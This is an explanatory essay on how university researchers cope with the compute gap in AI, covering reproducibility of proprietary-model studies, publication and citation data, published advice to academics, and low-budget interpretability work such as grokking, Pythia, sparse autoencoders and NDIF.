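Only 14% of model mentions gave the exact version, so a model that is still running may not be the version used in the paper. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2026 review of 85 software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI models. None of the studies could be fully reproduced.

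A paper can be right even if nobody can rerun its experiments. If it released the model's answers, others can still check the scoring and the statistics, but they can't test a new explanation or find out whether a slightly different question would have changed the result. Dong and colleagues want authors to state the exact model version, how they accessed it, what they spent, and what a reader should do after the model is retired, such as using the saved answers or a named open-weight substitute. This takes very little effort, and it's hard to see a good reason to refuse.

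Psychologists now make the same complaint in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), which urges their field to prefer open models. The European Open Source AI Index reports calls to keep retired models such as Claude Opus 3 available for research, and notes that doing so goes against their makers' business interests. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its retired models, but preserving the weights does not by itself let outsiders run the models.

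Open-weight models remain available as long as someone keeps a copy, and more than half of papers since 2023 have used at least one. But these models are mostly small, with a median of 8 billion parameters, which is about what fits comfortably on one GPU without compression. So academics often have to choose between a strong model that may become unavailable and a weaker one they can keep.

### What the language conferences publish now

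Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLLMs* that by late 2024, large language models were the subject of more than 75% of papers at a group of leading conferences, mostly on language. That share had risen more than fivefold since 2022. Studying what the models get wrong has become one of the main things academics do. By early 2025, over 30% of papers on these models, including preprints, discussed their limitations, most often in reasoning.

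In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted 447 papers on "large language models" at the 2025 ACL conference, up from 5 in 2022. That was only about a tenth of the total because they counted papers by extracted keywords, and a paper on, say, medical summaries may use a language model without having it as a keyword. Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, so the older subject has survived in a much larger field.

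Language researchers are also publishing more at general machine learning conferences. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 people established in the field before 2021. Language conferences and journals published about 80% of their papers in 2020 and 63% in 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%, mostly because people sent work on the same topics to different conferences. Among newcomers, the share who started by publishing mainly at machine learning conferences rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024.

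Citations may be one reason language researchers publish at machine learning conferences. Jurgens matched papers on similar topics and found that those at machine learning conferences got about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the difference was 118%. Fame therefore can't explain the difference, but authors may also send their best work to those conferences. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) found that the ACL conference still had higher median citations than the other language conferences, although citations had not kept up with growth at any of the seven conferences studied.

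The 2026 ACL conference received 12,148 submissions, according to ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026). It accepted 2,296 for the main programme and 2,163 for Findings, a second tier for sound papers that miss the main one. Its special theme was explaining how models work, and it held a symposium on linguistics in the age of language models. The organisers had to reject more than 100 already accepted papers because they cited publications that did not exist.

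## Advice given since 2023 and what publication data say about it

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, academics began publishing advice for one another. Togelius and Yannakakis, both game AI professors, wrote mainly for junior colleagues wondering whether to stay in universities. Others published lists of thesis topics. Studies of thousands of papers now provide a partial check on this advice, although many of those papers came out before anyone could have followed it.

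### Thirteen options

Togelius and Yannakakis describe 13 options and decline to rank them.

| Option | How it could work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give up on high-impact work | Plenty of small technical questions remain for mid-tier journals | Suits people with permanent jobs who don't need promotion |
| Scale up anyway | Raise money for cloud computing and run one big experiment | Most experiments fail the first time, so one payment is not enough |
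| Scale the problem down | Show a method's advantage on a toy problem | Less publicity and perhaps less funding; language is hard to shrink |
| Reuse released models | Fine-tune a model that a company has already trained | Often works badly on data unlike the original training data |
| Analyse released models | Work out how they function, or find ways to break them | Adds no new abilities directly, and not everyone enjoys it |
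| Use reinforcement learning | The agent produces its own data by trial and error | Exploration takes a lot of computing |
| Use small models | Find the smallest model that does a job, for example inside a car | Small models can only do so much |
| Work in a specialised field | Bring AI to a subject that companies mostly ignore | Results rarely matter elsewhere, and the big AI conferences may reject them |
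| Pick a problem few people care about | Become an expert before it matters | Lonely, and it may never matter |
| Try things that shouldn't work | Failure costs a university less than a company | Grants reward safer work |
| Do work that would embarrass a company | Companies avoid it to protect their image | Safest for people with tenure or with no job to lose |
| Start a company | Gain real-world data, staff and computing | Investors want a product within about two years |
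| Collaborate with a company, or join one | Use its data and computing | The company may not allow publication |

A toy problem rarely makes a method influential by itself. One of Togelius and Yannakakis's examples is Behavior Transformers, a method for imitating recorded behaviour. Its inventors showed its advantage on a simple navigation task that a tiny network could solve. But they also tested it on popular game and robotics benchmarks, and Togelius and Yannakakis expect those tests to make it influential.

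Specialised fields may be the easiest option to try, because many people at a university have unsolved research problems. One of the two professors ran into an anthropologist and an analytical chemist in a corridor and began discussing projects for the three of them. Choosing a problem that nobody yet cares about is riskier. The two professors took that risk when they worked on generated game levels.

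As an example of work that a company would avoid, "Choose Your Weapon: Survival Strategies for Depressed AI Academics" describes an autocomplete program that co-author Julian Togelius helped build. The program assumes that the user wants to write like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd gay erotica and political satire. The joke was meant to question what writing software treats as "neutral" English. Togelius and his co-author doubt that Amazon or Google would have let their researchers publish it.

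The main example given of something that shouldn't have worked is deep learning itself. Researchers kept working on neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to expect them to fail. The example is slightly unfair, because few people remember the stubborn researchers who turned out to be wrong.

Several of these options conflict with how universities hire. A student who needs several first-author papers can't easily spend years on an idea that will probably fail. Togelius and Yannakakis therefore want universities to reward failed attempts, stop expecting a steady stream of papers at the top conferences, and stop making grants a condition of promotion. They also want companies to release training code along with weights, and to let academics propose joint projects. But they admit that a company may not benefit from stronger academic competitors.

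In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked researchers, "Are academics screwed?" None of the six who answered simply said yes. Kyunghyun Cho's entire answer was "No." Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University pointed to problems that need mathematics more than scale. For example, a molecule has no natural "up", so a network analyzing it should give the same answer however the molecule is turned, and a researcher can build that property into the network.

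Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University compared the situation with web search. Before Google, universities did the most exciting work on search. Afterwards academics fell far behind and moved on to other subjects, including neural networks. Lipton thinks this was fine, and it probably was for universities as a whole, though less so for someone halfway through a doctorate on search.

### Staying with the same problems

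Much of this advice is to work on something else, but Saphra and colleagues argue that researchers who care about problems that large models already handle don't have to leave them. They argue in part that small groups can catch up when hardware gets cheaper, as KenLM's users did in translation. They add that an efficient algorithm developed on cheap machines usually works on expensive ones too, so a small lab can contribute to the largest systems without owning one.

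They also recommend work on evaluation. More data and more GPUs bring predictable, diminishing returns, whereas a better way of measuring quality can improve every system that developers train or choose with it. Asking people which answers they prefer, the obvious method, works less well than it seems to because people have to combine fluency and accuracy into one judgement and tend to give fluency too much weight. They may rank a fluent answer containing an invented date above a clumsy but correct one, and a model trained on many such rankings learns to sound good.

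Scoring fluency and accuracy separately helps only partly, because raters who like one quality tend to rate the other higher too. Raters also disagree for good reasons, and averaging their scores hides the views of smaller groups. Saphra and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what people can do with a model's output. For a translation, researchers can count the edits a professional translator has to make, or check whether readers can answer questions about the text. Such studies depend more on careful design and willing participants than on GPUs.

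Lipton's answers to the same survey suggest a problem with this advice. For ten or fifteen years, an academic could propose a benchmark and hundreds of models would compete on it. Now companies test each new model on hundreds of benchmarks, so a new benchmark may get little attention. SWE-bench got a lot of attention, but it tested something customers were paying for.

Saphra and colleagues' most speculative suggestion is to design methods for chips that are not yet common, such as ones that save work by skipping the zeros in a network. Neural translation took off partly because GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for other purposes, happened to suit neural networks. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery". A student who correctly guesses which chips will become common could be years ahead. Saphra and colleagues don't explain how to make that guess, though,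 and they acknowledge that history does not always repeat itself.

Their remaining advice is to work where data is scarce. Privacy law protects medical records, for example, and companies see little profit in collecting data on the English that poorer people speak. In 2020 Mohammed AlQuraishi similarly advised protein scientists to consider problems with messy data.

### A list of thesis topics

*Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed list, with 45 research directions in 14 areas. The group, mostly students, came from one language research lab at the University of Michigan. They had noticed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, listed "Large Language Models" beside "Computer Vision" in a call for experts but didn't mention natural language processing.

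The group wrote ideas on sticky notes, sorted them into themes and gave each theme to two or three students to develop. Each direction had to be big enough for a doctoral thesis, affordable for a university lab and possible without a paid API. The group excluded building large models. It also excluded tasks, such as summarising, on which large models merely lagged behind, which makes sense because the next model may well catch up.

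They give three kinds of reason why large models had not made a topic obsolete:

- The models need too much data, or lack reasoning or a connection to the physical world. Topics include rare languages, numerical reasoning and how children learn to speak.
- The right data is missing. Topics include gestures, sign language, healthcare and education.
- The work could make the models better. Topics include fairness, privacy, misinformation and interpretability.

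The first reason for choosing a topic, that models could not handle it in early 2023, has held up worst. Companies soon made reasoning one of their main goals, and by 2026 they had moved into mathematics. Child language is still a good topic, because a child learns from far less text than a model does, and building a bigger model does not explain how. Missing data is a more lasting reason to choose a topic. But a company that wants medical records can pay for them, so a university group is safer if it has a partner the company lacks, such as a hospital or a school for deaf children.

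*Defining a New NLP Playground*, another such list by Li, Han and colleagues, proposed more than 20 other directions, also big enough for a dissertation. Students could find plenty of topics in these lists, but they couldn't use them to predict which ones a company would take up the next year.

### An earlier warning from cloud computing

Academics in another field had already seen that choosing problems badly can leave their work with little effect. In *Academic Cloud Computing Research* (2014), Barker, Varghese and colleagues, all at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, suspected that cloud computing would be no different if academics had never worked on it.

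Most academic work dealt with operations inside the data centre, such as how to share out machines, storage and network connections. Estimates put Amazon's main cloud service at about 156,000 to 454,000 servers, while an academic test system had tens or hundreds. A method that worked on 10 machines might fail on 10,000, and an outsider had no way to find out. Some researchers used simulated data centres, but nobody had checked the simulators against real ones, which kept changing.

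Others made small improvements to Hadoop, a widely used program for spreading a calculation over many machines. Barker and colleagues objected to this work because companies had the same difficulties, could test solutions at full scale, and were already solving them, not because they thought it was irrelevant. They also complained that much "cloud" research was older work on computer clusters, renamed because the funding had moved.

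Academics were advised to accept the cloud as it was and work on how people used it. Programmers needed better ways to write and debug software that ran on thousands of machines, and scientists needed help getting the most computation from a fixed budget. Anyone could study these problems by renting machines. The best example was Spark, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, did some of Hadoop's work faster, and was adopted by major companies. But Berkeley's lab had close ties to cloud companies, so an ordinary department could not have counted on the same success.

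This opinion paper doesn't count how many academic projects failed. As a useful test, it suggests asking whether a group can check its result without the company's machines. A tool for running or examining a released model passes this test, but a new pretraining method fails if it only matters for models a thousand times larger than the group can train.

### Who trains the large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measures how far universities have withdrawn from building large systems. From about 650 notable models, the researchers selected those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. University labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone built 81%. The researchers excluded models that were notable only for being widely used, because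 companies' larger customer bases would have given them an unfair advantage.

In 2022 developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters. Companies built 16 of them without partners, and universities built one.

The same study analysed roughly 1.2 million papers in the 25 largest areas of machine learning, using OpenAlex, an open database of publications. It counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "expensive". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these words in an area was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%.

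The drop in the academic share of papers is equally consistent with academics being pushed out and with companies joining in. Suppose an area has 80 papers by academics and 20 by companies. If the companies then publish 60 more, the academic share drops from 80% to 50% even if no academics leave. The share also drops when a professor adds a co-author from Google.

Besiroglu and colleagues also counted papers that studied BERT or its close relatives at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They read each paper that mentioned BERT and excluded those that only used it for comparison. The count more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Some of these papers came from companies, but the rise suggests researchers quickly take up a good model when its owner releases it.

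Academic teams had one advantage, which was that they released their code more often. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model, all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, compared with an estimated 49% for all-company teams. The sample is small, but the difference matters to anyone who plans to build on other people's models.

### What accepted papers work on

Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 5,889 were about foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models such as GPT or Llama. Their share rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. About three-quarters of the foundation model papers they collected, including some rejected ones, had a senior author at a university, so academics were still working on the subject.

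In 49% of the papers, the researchers ran finished models, and in another 36% they fine-tuned or otherwise adapted them. Only 13% of the papers were mainly about pretraining, and those projects used significantly more GPUs. Across all the accepted papers, the median was four GPUs, but the average was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of them.

Only 1.5% of the papers mainly introduced software tools, which is surprisingly few given how much KenLM and FlashAttention helped other researchers. Perhaps conferences don't regard tools as research, or students assume they don't.

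Having more GPUs didn't obviously help a paper get accepted. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences to publish its rejected papers, these had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted papers, but the two groups looked very similar overall. One attendee at CVPR in 2026 did report that having more GPUs was a large advantage. Computer vision may need more computing, or the pressure to use more may have grown since 2024.

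The GPU figures are less reliable than the paper counts. Only about 17% of papers stated how many GPUs the researchers had used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, recruiting them through university email lists and social media. The first authors gave a GPU count for 288 papers. Human readers found a count in only 172 of the papers, and the language model that had processed the whole collection found one in 116. For papers with both a survey count and a published count, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out.

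### GPUs and citations

The largest study of whether more GPUs bring more influence comes from Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, took 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three language conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured the largest set of GPUs each paper reported:

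capability = number of GPUs × top speed of each

Eight A100s at 312 trillion operations a second give 2,496 trillion. The median in 2025 was 1,248 trillion, which is exactly four A100s.

Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most GPU capability held 84 to 90% of the total capability but received only 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. Comparing these shares is somewhat misleading, because the group was selected for its GPU capability and so was bound to hold most of it. A better comparison is with the 20% of citations the group would have received if capability made no difference. Its actual share means that its papers received, on average, about 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations as the others.

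Some of that difference comes from the topics people choose and the size of their teams. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for both when they compared papers from the same conference and year. This left 2,194 papers for the citation comparison.

| Outcome for a paper | Change with ten times the capability |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic that year | Up 3.5 percentile points |
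| Citation rank by OpenAlex's own fields | Up 1.3 points, which could be chance |
| Expected number of citations | Up 61% |
| Probability of being among the most-cited tenth | Up 3.8 percentage points |
| Probability of winning an award | Up 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance |

By the first measure, a typical paper that used 40 A100s instead of four would move from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. The estimated range for this gain is 1.3 to 5.8 points. Knowing a paper's computing capability explained less than half a percent more of the variation in these ranks.

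The same increase can mean both 3.5 percentile points and 61% more citations because a few papers get a huge share of all citations. In Hao and colleagues' collection, foundation model papers had a mean of 40 citations and a median of eight. Papers with 500 and 5,000 citations have nearly the same percentile rank, but the expected number of citations depends heavily on such papers. Extra GPUs may therefore do little for an ordinary paper and still make a rare hit more likely. Computing power doesn't ensure influence, as the study's title states, but the results don't show that it hardly matters.

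Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also found that scale goes with more citations across science as a whole. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, they examined about 522,000 papers that cite foundation models and identified those that had actually used one. Among papers from the same year and field, those using a model with ten times as many parameters got about 20% more citations. That is close to the 19% that Chen and colleagues found in one of their calculations, although that study measured GPUs rather than model size. Neither study shows that scale causes the extra citations, because a well-funded lab may use bigger models and also have better-known authors.

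### What the figures leave out

Chen and colleagues could calculate capability for only 38.5% of their papers. They found little sign that company involvement or international collaboration affected who reported GPUs, but papers that reported them may differ from the rest in other ways. Someone who used GPT-4 through an API may have relied on thousands of GPUs and reported none. Capability also measures what hardware a lab had, not how long it ran, so eight A100s count the same whether a student used them for an hour or a month.

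Citations are also a poor measure of value. A careful study of sign language may help many people but receive few citations, because few researchers work on the subject. A paper can also receive hundreds of citations because many researchers want to beat its results.

The most serious problem is that researchers choose topics that their hardware can handle. In Chen and colleagues' data, papers on AI agents and code used far more capable hardware than papers on grammar or sentiment. A student with four GPUs who wants to study pretraining might give up and write a good paper on grammar instead. If that paper does as well as other papers on grammar, the data show no penalty for having few GPUs, even though the student never got to write the pretraining paper. Comparing papers within a topic makes this problem worse, because it leaves out any benefit a group gets from having enough computing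 power to enter a busier topic.

Much of the data also predates the advice, so it can't show whether people who followed the advice did better. Besiroglu and colleagues' figures stop in about 2022, and Chen and colleagues used citations only for papers up to 2023.

### Which advice the data support

The evidence is clearest against a single lab trying to compete on scale. By 2022, universities had lost most of their share of the largest models, and the typical project with four GPUs could not have regained it.

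The advice to reuse and analyse released models has the most support in the publication data. Most accepted papers already do this, it usually takes a few GPUs, and within a topic the typical paper using modest hardware receives only slightly fewer citations. But a student who follows the advice will be one of many doing similar work. The data show that such work is feasible and publishable, but not that the next paper of this kind will be worth much.

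Most users of small models work outside AI research. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and that scientists typically used models at least three years old. A group that makes a small model work well for biologists or physicists therefore has an audience that companies building the largest models may neglect. This fits Togelius and Yannakakis's advice to talk to people in other departments.

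Working with a company is associated with better hardware. In Chen and colleagues' data, papers with at least one industry author reported about 85% more hardware capability than others on similar topics. The data don't show whether the academics on those papers were able to choose the research question.

The evidence on Saphra and colleagues' advice is mixed. Median hardware capability in the language papers rose nearly 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, more than twice as fast as Moore's law would predict, so following the hardware did let researchers do much more. But the compute used to train notable models grew far faster, so the gap kept widening. Evaluation didn't require especially little computing power either. Papers on datasets and evaluation reported more capable hardware than the median paper, probably because testing many open-weight models means running them all.

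These studies offer almost no evidence on the riskier options, such as working on obscure problems or ideas that seem unlikely to work. A project that fails completely produces no conference paper, and one that succeeds in a small field may appear at a conference missing from the studies' data. Testing the advice would require following several hundred doctoral students from their first year, including those who never publish.

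## Interpretability research on a university budget

Analysing models that someone else has trained was the advice to academics with the most support in the publication data. Interpretability researchers do this most thoroughly. They study how a model turns input into output, mostly by examining its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

### From university labs to company teams

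Universities did much of the early work. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced Network Dissection, which finds out what individual units in a vision network respond to. They collected images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, a program marked the places where it was most active and compared them with each label:

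overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, a dog covers 200 and they share 60, together they cover 240 pixels and the overlap is 60/240, or 0.25. The team counted a unit as a detector if its overlap was above 0.04. A network trained only to name the type of place in a photo had a unit that detected table lamps.

Language researchers relied more on probing, as in the search for grammar inside BERT. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from a finished model's activations, such as which words were verbs. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned the task itself.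 In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang at Stanford proposed a check that needs little computing power. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained another probe to predict those labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original result is weak evidence about the model.

In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues changed individual facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They then added noise to the words "Space Needle", which spoiled the answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring those in certain middle layers brought "Seattle" back. Their method, ROME, rewrites a fact by adjusting one matrix in one of these layers. Although the edits worked, the reason for choosing those layers became much weaker a year later, when Peter Hase and colleagues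 found that this kind of tracing gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit.

Companies were building large teams by then. Chris Olah led influential work on vision networks at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where the interpretability team turned to language models. Neel Nanda worked on that team before moving to independent research and then to DeepMind (Filan, 2023). In 2024 Anthropic catalogued millions of concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that no university could inspect.

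### A network that learned to add

Nanda's independent work includes the best-known tiny model that researchers have understood almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. They used a clock with 113 positions and trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Three of the five authors were independent researchers and two were at Berkeley.

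The network has about 227,000 parameters. Training it takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. An A100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish in five seconds. Small networks use a GPU much less efficiently than that, so the actual run would take longer, but anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can repeat the study.

The network soon got all its training sums right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds:

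1. It places each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the two numbers into the angle of their sum, using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It scores each possible answer c with

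   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from all the circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. When k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands very close to the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is nearly a full turn of 113. It scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. When k is 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

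The team then tested the explanation by altering the network. The ten directions in the table are the cosine and sine for each of the five circles.

| Change to the trained network | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

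Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7, so the network did worse than guessing when the researchers removed the parts that should have mattered under their explanation. It improved when they removed everything else. Few explanations of larger models have passed such a strict test.

Once the team knew the network's method, they could also measure how it developed. The circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy on new sums jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, and the circles needed smaller weights than memorising did. The ability had therefore been developing long before it seemed to appear. But working out what to measure had taken a lot of manual work, and the measures apply only to this task.

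### Other ways to add

Even this small problem had more than one solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, an MIT study, trained similar networks and found that small changes in design led to a different method. The "Pizza" networks average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. Their scores follow

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

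The extra factor is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The networks got around this by using several circles. For one network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

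In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods are versions of a more general one. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the answer where these sets overlap. They also show that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size.

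Researchers are still working on the problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine which circles a network uses. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that had learned from partly wrong answers. These networks got only 0.4% of sums right, but idealised networks built from the patterns in their weights got 95.8% right, so the original networks already contained much of the method. In October, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) noted that earlier work had not fully explained why training finds circles at all.

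This is a good record for a problem that needs almost no computing power, but it also shows that researchers can spend years on a toy problem. Whether those years were worthwhile depends largely on whether anything similar happens in real language models.

### Models with saved training stages

Nanda and colleagues could save their network at every stage of training. Few universities can do that with a useful language model, so in 2023 EleutherAI publicly released Pythia, a set of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 saved stages of each. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare different sizes at the same point in training.

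The Pythia team tested whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it reads late in training. The order made little difference, so a developer could not protect private data just by moving it to the beginning. The team also repeated the last part of training from a saved checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and this reduced gender bias on a standard test. The repeated part covered the last 7% of the text, or about 21 billion tokens. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, that takes roughly 390 A100-hours, compared with about 5,600 for the full run.

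Saved stages also let Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues check whether explanations of small models apply to larger ones. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they followed the parts that handle several simple tasks. These parts sometimes changed during training, but the overall method usually stayed the same, and models of different sizes gained abilities after training on similar amounts of text. The result is encouraging, though even the largest of these models is tiny by industry's standards. Ai2 later released saved stages from much longer training runs of its OLMo models.

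### Sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope

Explaining a language model neuron by neuron rarely works, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction.

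A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that tries to find these directions. It takes a model's activations x at one layer, converts them into a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Training sets the matrices A and D and the offsets b and d. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. The loss penalises both a poor copy and the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. Suppose λ is 0.1. A copy with a squared error of 0.5 and total feature strength of 4 has a loss of 0.9. A better copy, with an error of 0.1 but a total strength of 9, has a loss of 1.0, so training favours the simpler one. (The columns of D have a fixed length. Otherwise the program could make the strengths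 tiny and the columns huge.)

Researchers train the SAE without specifying which concepts it should find. A person or another language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature, for example as "legal language".

Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to decades of earlier work on breaking signals down into a few parts. In September 2023, a small group of mostly independent researchers led by Hoagy Cunningham applied SAEs to the Pythia language models, weeks before Anthropic published its own version. Companies then had the advantage in scaling SAEs up.

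In 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The project used over 20% of the compute that had trained GPT-3. That is an estimated 140,000 A100-hours, or about 12 times the compute of a median academic project. By a similar estimate, a university could train one of the smaller SAEs in about 50 A100-hours, most of them spent running Gemma to produce the activations. But few students could train a full set before starting their research. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers the newer Gemma 3 models.

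### AxBench and other inexpensive tests

Free tools also made it easy to check whether SAEs were useful. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, released AxBench, which compares SAEs with simpler methods on Gemma 2. One task is to detect whether a text involves a given concept. Another is steering, which means changing a model's activations as it generates an answer so that the answer involves the concept.

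One simple rival takes the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

direction = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

A program detects the concept by measuring how far new activations point in this direction, and steers the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations. The calculation takes seconds once the activations are available.

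The difference of averages scored 0.94 on detection and SAEs scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For steering, another language model scored each answer out of 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instructions and read fluently. SAEs scored 0.17, the difference of averages 0.24 and a new trained method 0.54. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89.

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied that AxBench had used the wrong features for steering. A feature may respond to text about a subject without making the model write about it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This is a fair objection to the steering scores, but it doesn't explain the poor detection scores.

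A broader defence of SAEs is that they can turn up a concept nobody thought of, while a difference of averages requires someone to name the concept first. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, similarly argues that SAEs are powerful for discovering unexpected things but that researchers with a clear target should build a dataset for it. DeepMind's interpretability team had expected classifiers based on SAEs to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team cut back its work on SAEs as a result, and three weeks later announced Gemma Scope 2.

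Other tests that need little computing power have raised doubts about the features. Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A standard automatic score rated the features about equally easy to interpret in both. The trained models' features were more abstract, so the SAEs had found something real in them, but the score did not reflect this difference. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose at EleutherAI trained SAEs on the same activations but from different random starting points. In one large SAE for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features matched between runs, so a list of features is only one of several possible descriptions of a model.

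None of these tests needed a frontier model. The researchers used weights and tools that others had released, and they thought to compare an elaborate method with a simple one or with a random network. Few companies have much reason to run such a comparison on a method they have just spent a year scaling up, though DeepMind ran one.

### Remote access to large open models

Downloading a model's weights doesn't help a lab that can't run it. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing them in GPU memory needs eleven 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, before the model processes any text, and the median academic project has four GPUs.

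The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models that researchers can share. Bau, now at Northeastern University, leads the project, which has $9 million from the NSF and uses machines at the University of Illinois. Researchers write experiments in ordinary Python with NDIF's free software, NNsight, and test them on a small model on their own computers. They can then change one setting to run the same experiments on a large model hosted by NDIF.

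An ordinary API returns only text and perhaps some probabilities, but NDIF's users can read the attention weights and the activations at any layer. They can also replace activations, add a steering direction, switch off part of the model, or calculate how a small change at one point would affect the output. For example, a user could repeat the Space Needle experiment on a model 270 times as large as GPT-2 XL. The server sends back only the results the user asks to save, so nobody has to transfer terabytes of activations.

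Many people can use one copy of the model at once because each person's changes apply only to their own request. This is far more efficient than giving every lab its own eleven GPUs. But users can't retrain the whole model this way, and they have to wait if too many others are using it. The service also can't offer closed models. By 2025 it had made the 405-billion-parameter Llama available, and the best open-weight models have since grown much larger.

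### Do findings on small models carry over?

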